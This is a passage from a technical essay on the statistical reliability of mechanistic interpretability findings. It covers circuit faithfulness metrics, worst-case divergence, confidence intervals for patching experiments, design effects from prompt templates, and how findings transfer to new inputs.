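For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts, giving a million pairs. A counterfactual IOI prompt could differ from its clean prompt in place and object as well as names. They also ran a milder test with the original, more closely matched pairs.

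| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

For IOI, the matched pairs are the better example of a good average hiding failures, because the mean for unrestricted pairs is poor. The matched pairs had a mean divergence of 0.59, but the worst pair's divergence was nearly 9, or 15.47 standard deviations above the mean. On the worst matched prompts, the full model gave the right name, while the circuit confidently repeated the subject or took a name from the counterfactual prompt.

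Many of the worst unrestricted IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give further evidence for this pattern and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs contain one of these objects, although four of those six use the same clean sentence. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the counterfactual prompt appears to contain only men's names, which is another possible explanation. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts that vary the object and the names independently.

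A large divergence isn't always a serious failure. The worst Greater-Than pairs combined a year such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, with a counterfactual year ending in 01, which allows almost any. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten worst cases.

### How ablation choices change the score

The other paper, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The methods differed in six ways:

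- the size of the units
- whether to ablate whole components or single edges
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove clean activations or restore them
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit, which the original study had reported as 87% faithful. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when they kept the circuit's edges only at its specified token positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at all token positions also lowered the scores. BABA prompts scored consistently higher than ABBA prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues later found a more extreme case of this dependence on the ablation method, in the gap between edge-level and source-level scores.

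Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation partly defines the task. In one example, they use a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical value, so the circuit can leave the edge out. When the search and the reference circuit used the same type of ablation, all three search algorithms they tested recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

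Faithfulness also varied widely between prompts under the same method. For the IOI circuit, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. The paper encourages researchers to report both average and worst-case performance.

### Dividing by almost nothing

Wu and colleagues replied in 2026 that this variation between prompts is largely harmless. Let Q be the output measure on the clean prompt minus the same measure on the counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is the circuit's Q divided by the model's Q, and unfaithfulness is the distance of this ratio from 1. The figures below are invented.

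| Prompt | Model's Q | Circuit's Q | Faithfulness | Unfaithfulness | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 21 | 20 | 0.1 |

The circuit is off by 0.1 on both prompts, but its unfaithfulness is 100 times higher on the second because the model's Q is 100 times smaller.

The order of averaging also affects the faithfulness score. The mean of the two scores is 10.9, but averaging the Qs first and then dividing gives 0.2525/0.2525, or exactly 1, because the two errors cancel. In this invented example, only the mean raw gap shows the size of the error. The original 87% for IOI came from averaging before dividing, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by averaging the scores of individual prompts.

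To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each prompt, so the variation couldn't come from using one average circuit for all of them. On one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but some larger circuits had an unfaithfulness of about 80. Because scores can jump like this as circuits grow, they used the worst score among circuits of a given size or larger.

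Unfaithfulness had a negative rank correlation with the absolute size of the model's Q, while the raw gap had a positive one. On prompts with a Q close to zero, the circuit therefore tended to have a worse unfaithfulness score but a smaller raw gap. Both trends held for all templates of agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Part of the reason is what Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. When a prompt produces a stronger behaviour, the most important edges contribute much more, while minor edges contribute only slightly more. Suppose the main edge contributes 0.80 on a strong prompt and 0.08 on a weak one, while four minor edges contribute 0.02 each on both. A circuit with only the main edge misses 0.08 on both prompts, which is 9% of the strong prompt's total of 0.88 but 50% of the weak prompt's total of 0.16.

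However, this example can't produce an unfaithfulness of 20 or 80. If all the contributions are positive and add up, leaving some out can't raise unfaithfulness above 1. It can go much higher when contributions have opposite signs and nearly cancel. If two edges contribute 0.50 and −0.49, the model's Q is 0.01, and a circuit with only the first edge has an unfaithfulness of 49. The raw gap is 0.49, so a change that barely affects the model has a large effect on the circuit. I would not call that harmless, and a correlation across prompts can't rule out individual cases like it.

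A score of 80 doesn't determine the size of the raw gap either. With probabilities as the measure, the gap can't exceed 2, so the model's Q must be at most 0.025, but the gap could be anywhere from almost 0 to 2.

A small Q can also have different causes. The model may give little probability to any of the verbs, in which case we learn little about agreement from the prompt. Or it may favor the same verb form whether the noun is singular or plural, in which case it gets one version wrong. Rai and colleagues similarly warn that if a model is much less accurate on one variant of a task than on another, a drop in faithfulness on that variant may be due to its difficulty rather than a change of mechanism.

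### Failures that remain

Small denominators can't explain the steering results, which are raw changes in logits, or the KL divergences. In the worst IOI pair, the model preferred the right name more strongly than average. Its logit for Tiffany, the right name, was 5.7 higher than for Sean, compared with an average difference of 3.56 for this task.

Zhang and colleagues found another failure by comparing the circuits' answers with the model's separately on prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. They tested the manual IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and three automated ones, using mean ablation. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

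The manual circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since the model is wrong on only about 0.9% of prompts, overall agreement would still be about 98.8%. There are only two candidate names, so a circuit that always solved the task would reproduce none of the model's errors. The manual circuit is close to that, so it explains the model's correct answers much better than its errors.

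Circuits might have trouble reproducing a model's errors simply because many are near ties, where a tiny disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model preferred by similar margins. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder ARC science questions, one circuit agreed with the model on 80.0% of correct answers before matching and 46.7% after, compared with 54.9% of errors. Near ties can account for the gap there. On IOI, a gap remained after matching for every circuit and ablation method.

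The causes of the missing IOI errors could also be found. Adding a selected set of heads at particular positions to the manual circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did worse, as did a control that biased the output. Giving errors half the total weight during an automated search helped less, raising error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowering agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

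One EAP-IG circuit for the docstring task does not have this weakness. It reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

### Mean, percentile or worst case?

A mean is the right summary when gains on some prompts can make up for losses on others, and the dataset has the same mix of prompts as the target population. A developer who wants a chatbot to be more formal overall might accept a steering vector that makes the replies to 10% of questions less formal. The forum post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. The share of prompts with an effect in the wrong direction is also useful, since a large variance alone doesn't show whether any effects are reversed.

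A percentile can support a claim about most prompts, such as "the divergence is below 4 on 99% of them". uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many prompts such a claim requires. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sixth-largest divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution. Their million pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 counterfactual prompts, so they suggest treating the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples.

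Even the 99th percentile can miss a small group of inputs that matters. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so a circuit could fail on all of those prompts without affecting the 99th percentile. Such a group needs its own score when researchers can identify it in advance.

The worst case matters when a single failure is unacceptable or when the claim is about every input. The largest error in a sample is a lower bound on the largest error across all inputs, and finding rare failures usually requires searching for them deliberately.

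The raw gap or the KL divergence is a better measure than faithfulness for percentiles and maxima. Ranking prompts by faithfulness tends to put those with the smallest Q at the extremes, and the circuit may make its largest errors on other prompts.

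## How can a sample of prompts support a general claim?

Patching 1,000 prompts gives the exact effect on each one. Any claim about other prompts is an inference from that sample, and it can be wrong because the sample is too small or because its prompts are too alike.

### Testing circuits as hypotheses

An early paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), turned three ideas about what a circuit should be into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit, and a small model's induction circuit, which continues "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

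The equivalence test checks whether the circuit scores higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of the prompts. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the full model's scores. If they do, some of the mechanism lies outside the circuit.

The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this many times to learn how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. The test flags an edge of the real circuit if removing it clearly doesn't have a larger effect than 90% of those removals.

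| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones. The IOI circuit scored higher than the full model on 24% of prompts, while the other three circuits did so on 10% or fewer. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Still, both circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

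A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless there is enough evidence to reject it, so a small sample makes passing easier. With the 10-point tolerance and the usual 5% significance level, a circuit that outscores the model on 2 of 10 prompts passes, but one that outscores it on 20 of 100 fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the tests miss a real difference. The induction dataset had only 40 text sequences, so the induction circuit's pass on the independence test is weak evidence. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest passes.

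### Certifying an average

An interval reverses the burden of proof, because a small sample gives a wide interval that supports hardly any claim. Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), the method that Asiaee proposed in 2026, applies this to patching experiments in four steps:

1. Declare the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions. For IOI, this could be prompts from the generator of Wang and colleagues, each with a counterfactual containing three unrelated names, and an intervention that always restores the same three heads.
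2. Choose a score that lies between 0 and 1 for every combination of input and intervention.
3. Draw n combinations independently from the declared distributions and calculate their scores.
4. Report the average score with an interval around it.

How to score each prompt depends on the claim. If the claim is that a simpler model reproduces the network, the score can be 1 when the two give the same answer under matching interventions and 0 when they don't. If the claim is that some heads carry a behaviour, the score can be how much of the gap between the counterfactual and clean runs closes when those heads are restored, as a share of the whole gap. A claim about most prompts can also be expressed as a claim about an average. If each prompt scores 1 when the component's effect exceeds 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the average score is the share of prompts on which the component matters.

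The interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1:

P(|sample average − true average| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To be wrong by more than ε with a probability of at most δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. An error of at most 0.05 then requires 3.69/0.005, or 738 prompts.

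| Largest error (±) | Prompts for 95% confidence | Prompts for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 6,623 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Halving the error takes four times as many prompts, but increasing the confidence takes relatively few more. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 prompts are enough whether the generator can produce 297,000 prompts or infinitely many.

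Scores must lie between 0 and 1, which is harder to arrange with raw logit differences, though they are otherwise the better measure. Suppose a head's effect always lies between −10 and 10 logits. Adding 10 and dividing by 20 gives a valid score that still distinguishes help from harm, unlike the recovery score that sets negative values to zero. But an error of 0.05 on this score corresponds to an error of one logit, and estimating the average effect to within 0.1 logits would take 73,778 prompts.

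### Checking the results along the way

Most researchers check their results as they go, for example after 100 prompts and again after 200, and stop when the answer seems clear. Repeated checking makes errors more likely. With ordinary 95% intervals, five equally spaced checks raise the chance that at least one interval misses the true average from 5% to about 14%.

One solution is to divide the 5% among all possible checks. Asiaee allows an error probability of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) at sample size n. These probabilities add up to δ over all n, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. The researcher can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time. This widens the interval after 738 prompts from ±0.05 to ±0.11, and narrowing it to ±0.05 takes 4,172 prompts.

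A second method gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. Take any candidate value m for the true average, and imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against m. Each new score B multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 + λ(B − m),

where λ is the bet, positive if the gambler expects scores above m and negative for scores below it. The gambler may use all the earlier scores to choose the next bet. If m is correct, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval consists of every m against which the gambler has not yet reached 20.

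Suppose every score is 1 and the candidate is m = 0.9. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, λ = ½, each score multiplies the capital by 1.05. The capital passes 20 after 62 scores, which rules out 0.9. In Asiaee's experiments, where the gambler starts with no bet and adjusts it gradually, reaching the same conclusion took 64 samples. Dividing up the error probability took 889, because the bound from Hoeffding's inequality is just as wide when the scores are identical as when they vary between 0 and 1.

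Asiaee also simulated a researcher who checks the interval after every 10 samples and stops as soon as it excludes a chosen value. The 95% betting interval contained the true average in 96.6% of 500 runs.

### Results for digits and names

Asiaee first tested CIF on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The explanation being tested is a smaller version of the network, with fewer than the original 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test swaps some of the layer's values between two images, makes the matching swap in the smaller network, and checks whether the two networks predict the same digit. In the second experiment, Asiaee restored 3 to 13 heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the logit difference this recovered. In the table, "Hoeffding" means the version that allows repeated checks.

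| Explanation | Average score | Claim | Samples, Hoeffding | Samples, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 256 most variable units kept | 0.990 | At least 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| | | At least 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
| Digits, units merged into 256 | 0.984 | At least 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| | | At least 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |
| IOI, 3 heads | 0.964 | At least 0.90 | Over 2,000 | 110 |
| | | At least 0.95 | Over 2,000 | 840 |
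| IOI, 13 heads | 0.972 | At least 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
| | | At least 0.95 | Over 2,000 | 357 |

The digit results are for mild interventions, which swap each unit with probability 0.1. At a probability of 0.5, the first explanation's score fell from 0.990 to 0.689 and the second's fell from 0.984 to 0.559. None of the reduced networks could be certified at 0.90.

Whether a comparison is conclusive can also depend on the type of interval. At the higher swap probability, merging units did better than keeping a random 256 by about 0.033. The betting interval for this difference was ±0.016, which excludes zero, but the Hoeffding interval was ±0.067, which includes it. Both intervals came from a paired comparison, which tested the two explanations on the same images with the same swaps, so differences in difficulty between tests cancel out.

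A precise interval may establish little about a mechanism, as the IOI results show. Three Name Mover Heads recover almost as much as 13 heads, but the other ten may still be important. The restored outputs come from a clean run, in which earlier heads had already detected the repeated name and directed the Name Mover Heads to the right name. The certificate therefore supports the claim that these three outputs are sufficient once the upstream computation has been done. As Asiaee says, CIF makes the estimate of a chosen score reliable, but the researcher still has to choose a suitable score.

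### Looking for failures without changing the claim

A researcher who has seen a few failures will want to test more cases like them. This helps the researcher find out what goes wrong, but it biases the average. Suppose 90% of the declared interventions are type A, with a failure rate of 10%, and 10% are type B, with a failure rate of 90%. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the researcher draws half of the tests from the declared distribution and uses only type B for the other half, then 55% of the tests are type B, and the raw failure rate is 54%.

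Asiaee corrects this by weighting each score by the intervention's declared probability divided by its actual probability of selection. Type A gets a weight of 0.90/0.45 = 2, and type B gets 0.10/0.55 = 0.18. The weighted average is 0.45 × 2 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.9, which is 18% again. The researcher can change the focus as results come in, as long as each choice comes before the score it affects. Always drawing a fixed share of tests from the declared distribution limits the weights; if that share is half, no weight can exceed 2.

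Plain random sampling needed fewer samples than either focused method in this experiment. To show that one explanation's score was below 0.70, random sampling needed a median of 88 samples over five runs, compared with 118 for sampling focused on previous failures and 201 for sampling focused on units with large outgoing weights. To certify another explanation at 0.90, the medians were 1,217 for random sampling, 3,800 for the focus on failures and 1,708 for the focus on weights. Asiaee concludes that focused sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying success. In these figures, it needed more samples than random sampling for both tasks, but fewer extra samples for finding failures. Five runs are too few to settle the comparison. Failures were also common in this experiment, and focusing should help more when they are rare.

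CIF lets the researcher choose interventions in this way, but the researcher must still draw inputs at random from the declared distribution. The same weights would work for prompts if the researcher knew each prompt's probability under both distributions. Researchers can realistically know these probabilities for prompts from a template generator, but not for ordinary text.

### Why 3,000 prompts can be worth 59

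All of these sample sizes assume that the prompts are drawn independently. Prompts from one template share their syntax, length and most of their words, so if a head has an unusually large effect on one, it probably has a large effect on the others too. A second prompt from the same template therefore adds less information than a prompt from a new template.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit patients through doctors. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, describe a trial in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures similarity within groups as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. For patients of the same doctor, ρ was only 0.017, but this reduced the 128 patients to the equivalent of 84 independent ones.

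To see why, let B be the variance between the average effects of different templates and W the variance within a template. If the researcher samples k templates and m prompts from each, the variance of the overall average is

B/k + W/(km) = [(B + W)/(km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ = B/(B + W).

The first factor on the right is the variance that km independent prompts would give. The second is the design effect. Kalton, Brick and Lê define it in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* as the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling method divided by its variance under an unrestricted random sample of the same size. They credit the term to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

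With 30 templates, 100 prompts from each, and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 3,000 prompts therefore give as much information as about 59 independent ones (3,000/50.5).

| Templates | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 50.5 | 59 |
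| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 500.5 | 60 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 5.5 | 545 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

Adding prompts to the same 30 templates barely helps here, because it shrinks W/(km), which is already tiny, and leaves B/k unchanged. Spreading the 3,000 prompts over 300 templates instead of 30 makes the sample nine times as informative.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but a researcher with per-prompt effects can calculate the real value for each component, and it could be higher. The balanced IOI dataset that Franco and colleagues used also has 3,000 prompts, but only 15 wordings. If a head's effect depended only on the wording, the correlation ρ among prompts with the same wording would be 1, and the dataset would give only as much information about the head's average effect as 15 independent prompts.

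If the claim is only about prompts from these 30 templates, prompts drawn at random from them are independent samples of the target population, and the usual intervals are valid. The design effect applies when the claim is about IOI prompts in general, because the 30 templates are then a sample of the possible ones. The same dataset can therefore support a precise claim about its own templates but only an imprecise one about templates in general. Asiaee doesn't report how many templates the IOI prompts came from, so the intervals of ±0.005 may be far too narrow for the broader claim.

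A simple way to make the broader claim is to treat each template as one observation. The average score within a template also lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the 30 averages. It gives an interval of ±0.25, compared with ±0.025 if we wrongly treat all 3,000 prompts as independent. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 for templates in general would take 738 templates.

Clustered standard errors usually give narrower intervals, but they rely on an approximation. The calculation takes each prompt's deviation from the overall average, adds up the deviations within each template, and squares each total. Two prompts from one template that are both 0.2 above average contribute (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16, whereas the same two deviations from different templates would contribute 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

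Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this method to tests of language models' abilities. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. This is a design effect of 9.3, which means that about a ninth as many independent questions would have given the same precision. On MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, the ratio of standard errors was 1.88. Translations of one question resemble paraphrases of one prompt, though Miller's results are for test scores rather than patching effects.

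Both kinds of standard error rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points, and an effective sample of 59 is well below that. A bootstrap that draws single prompts also treats similar prompts as independent, so for a claim about templates in general, it has to draw whole templates.

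### Finding the properties that matter

A high correlation within templates means that something about a template changes the component's effect. The most reliable way to identify the cause is to choose a few candidate properties in advance, such as name order or the distance between the two mentions of John, group the prompts by those properties, and estimate the average effect in each group.

Comparing two groups of prompts takes more prompts than estimating the overall average. If a researcher divides 1,000 prompts into two equal groups, the difference between the group averages has twice the standard error of the overall average, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many prompts. Mechanistic Validity's guide *Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, which interprets equal group averages as a sign of constant activity, shows an example run with 40 prompts. If these formed two groups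 of 20, Hoeffding's inequality would give each group's average score a margin of error of plus or minus 0.30.

A better design is to write each prompt in both versions. To study name order, a researcher can use the same template and names in ABBA and BABA order, then subtract the effect measured on one prompt from the effect measured on the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share. If the two effects have a correlation of 0.5 across pairs, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with unrelated prompts.

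Equal group sizes work well for comparing groups but less well for estimating the overall average. Kalton and colleagues describe a survey that interviews 1,000 people in each of a country's two regions, one of which has 80% of the population. If both regions have the same mean and variance, weighting the answers by the true population shares gives a national average only as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,471 people, despite the 2,000 interviews. A dataset with equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts would have the same proportional loss of precision if 80% of the target population were ABBA.

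A researcher with many candidate properties can use causal forests, for which Mechanistic Validity cites a 2018 paper by Stefan Wager and Susan Athey. Each decision tree splits the prompts at the property and cut-off that best separate large effects from small ones, then splits each group again. The forest estimates the effect for a new prompt by combining the estimates from the groups that prompt falls into across the trees. If the effect on each prompt is known exactly, an ordinary regression forest would do the same job, but it would still be worth borrowing what Wager and Athey call honesty, in which each tree uses one part of its data to choose the groups and another part to estimate their averages.

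Honesty matters because a search for groups will find them even where none exist. Suppose 1,000 effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and no property of the prompts influences them. Splitting the prompts at the median effect gives two groups with mean effects of 0.56 and 0.24. A standard test would put this difference at about 42 standard errors, even though the groups differ only in the effect used to split them. Clustering prompts by the effects of all 144 heads has the same problem, less obviously.

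The remedy, as with circuit families, is to describe each group by a property of the text and test that description on a second sample. If the groups' effects still differ, the finding doesn't depend on how the researcher found the groups. The new prompts should also come from new templates. Otherwise, a quirk of one template can create a group in the first sample and appear to confirm it in the second. The second sample also gives a better estimate of the difference, because the search tends to pick groups whose averages in the first sample were extreme by chance.

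Even with groups chosen in advance, testing many of them produces false positives. If a researcher tests 20 properties that have no influence, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test must be significant at the 0.25% level. A researcher who explores 20 properties in the first sample and tests only three of them in the second needs to correct for only three tests in the second, where the threshold is 1.7%.

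The same correction applies when a researcher scans components and reports those with the largest effects. With Hoeffding's inequality, the correction requires relatively few additional prompts, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. To estimate the effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small simultaneously, with an error of at most 0.05 for each, 1,732 prompts are enough, compared with 738 for a single head. For all 32,491 edges, 2,816 are enough, but an error of 0.05 is too large for most edges because their effects are much smaller than that. For large scans, Asiaee recommends the less strict alternative of controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported.

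### How common could exceptions be?

Suppose a head has an effect above 0.1 on every one of 100 random prompts. The sample can't prove that the head matters on all inputs, but it can limit how common exceptions are. If a share π of the population were exceptions, the probability of seeing none in n independent prompts would be (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and solve for the highest plausible rate:

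π = 1 − α^(1/n).

For n = 100 this gives 2.95%. For more than about 30 prompts, 3/n is a good approximation, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

| Prompts without an exception | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

With one exception in 100 prompts, the limit rises from 3.0% to about 4.7%, which does little harm to a claim about most inputs.

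Similar prompts weaken this bound, just as they widen an interval. Suppose a researcher tests 3,000 prompts, 100 from each of 30 templates, and finds no exceptions. For new prompts from the same templates, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the exception rate. For new templates, the researcher has only 30 cases, so up to 9.5% of templates could still produce exceptions often enough for 100 prompts to reliably reveal them.

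The rule also applies within groups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials that report side effects by age and sex. If only 20 of 1,000 prompts are in BABA order, finding no exceptions limits the exception rate to 0.3% overall but only to 14% among BABA prompts. To limit it to 1% in each name order, the researcher needs at least 299 prompts in each.

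Finding no failures in a sample is also weak evidence if the test could not have detected them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no harm to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For example, a recovery score that sets negative values to zero could not show a harmful effect for any component. None of these limits covers inputs that the sampling procedure could never have drawn.

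## When does a finding carry over to different inputs?

External validity is whether a finding holds outside the sampled population. Drawing more prompts from the same generator reduces sampling error but doesn't improve external validity. For example, a researcher who drew 100,000 prompts from a generator with 15 IOI templates would know a head's average effect on that generator's prompts almost exactly, but still wouldn't know its average effect on news text, because the generator can't produce newspaper articles.

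*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) cites a 1963 definition of external validity as the range of populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which an effect generalises. In a patching experiment, the result can change with the population, which is the set of prompts; with the treatment, which includes the counterfactual and the direction of the patch; and with the measurement, which could be a logit difference or a probability.

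Here the model stays the same and only the inputs change. Whether a finding in one model holds in another is a separate question. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five ways parts of two models could correspond, such as having the same function or emerging at the same stage of training.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals of harmful requests as an example. If changing an activation makes a model refuse more often on a set of prompts, this supports a claim about the tested conditions, but not about new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Even if a researcher finds the exact change that would have made the model refuse one jailbreak, extending that finding to other inputs requires an account of how the input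 determines the effect.

### Reweighting an average

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from experiments in the old population and observations in the new one, without repeating the experiment. In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and the researchers want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the Los Angeles effects, weighting each age group by its share of New York's population.

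For a language model, the same formula is

μ* = Σ τ(w) · P*(w),

where τ(w) is the conditional average effect among sampled prompts with property w, P*(w) is the share of the target population with that property, and the sum runs over all values of w. The researcher has to classify inputs from the target population, but doesn't have to patch any of them.

The invented head from earlier has an effect of 0.9 on complex sentences and 0 on simple ones. A third of the sample was complex, so the mean effect was 0.3. The mean would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in a population where 10% of inputs are complex, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 where 80% are.

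### What the formula assumes

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that writing on external validity mostly lists threats and seldom states the assumptions that would justify a generalisation. The main assumption behind reweighting is that the average effect within each group is the same in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of measured properties S-admissible if, given these properties and the treatment, the outcome does not depend on which population a case comes from.

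Carrying a finding over is easier with language models than with people in one way. New Yorkers may differ from Angelenos in ways that nobody measured, but the same network processes both the sampled prompts and the new ones. The full text of a prompt and its counterfactual would therefore always be S-admissible. But it would be useless for prediction, because most new texts don't occur in the sample. A researcher has to summarise the text with a few properties, and the summary can leave out an effect modifier.

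Pearl and Bareinboim use an example to show that adjusting for a proxy can be a mistake. Suppose the Los Angeles trial recorded language skills instead of age, and skills differ between Los Angeles and New York. The researchers may need to reweight the results if New Yorkers are older, but reweighting would be a mistake if New Yorkers are the same age and learn the language earlier. The researchers can't tell which is true from the data on skills.

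Sentence length can be a proxy in the same way. In the earlier invented sample, the head's average effect was 0.54 on long prompts and 0.06 on short ones, because 60% of the long prompts were complex but only 7% of the short ones were. For a population with 80% long inputs, reweighting by length predicts an average effect of 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.44. This prediction is correct if long inputs are complex as often as they were in the sample. If the long inputs are mostly shopping lists and no input in the population is complex, the true average is zero.

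The formula also requires every kind of input in the target population to occur in the sample. Suppose a quarter of the target is computer code, the sample contains no code, and the reweighted average for everything else is 0.3. If the effect on code could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the overall average is somewhere between −0.025 and 0.475, so even its sign is unknown.

The formula also fails if the counterfactual changes, because τ(w) then measures a different effect. Heimersheim and Nanda give examples for a clean prompt that begins with "John and Mary" and then repeats "John", so the answer is Mary, the second name. The counterfactual "John and Mary … Mary" changes both the answer and its position, while "Mary and John … Mary" changes the answer to John but keeps it as the second name. A head that tracks only the answer's position would have no measurable effect with the second counterfactual,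 and no reweighting of the prompts could recover its effect with the first. A researcher who expects both kinds of counterfactual to matter can include both in the dataset and treat the kind as another property w.

Finally, w must be a property that the patch can't change. Whether a backup head takes over, for example, doesn't qualify, because it depends partly on the patch. Pearl and Bareinboim show that such variables need a different formula, which weights each value by how common it is after the treatment.

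### The IOI circuit with an extra sentence

The IOI circuit is a good test of these assumptions because its discoverers listed its heads and also described its algorithm, which is to drop the repeated name and output the other. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts on which this algorithm should fail. The DoubleIO prompts insert a short statement, such as "Mary was happy", between the trip to the shop and John's gift. Both names now occur twice, so dropping the repeated names leaves nothing to output. The TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time.

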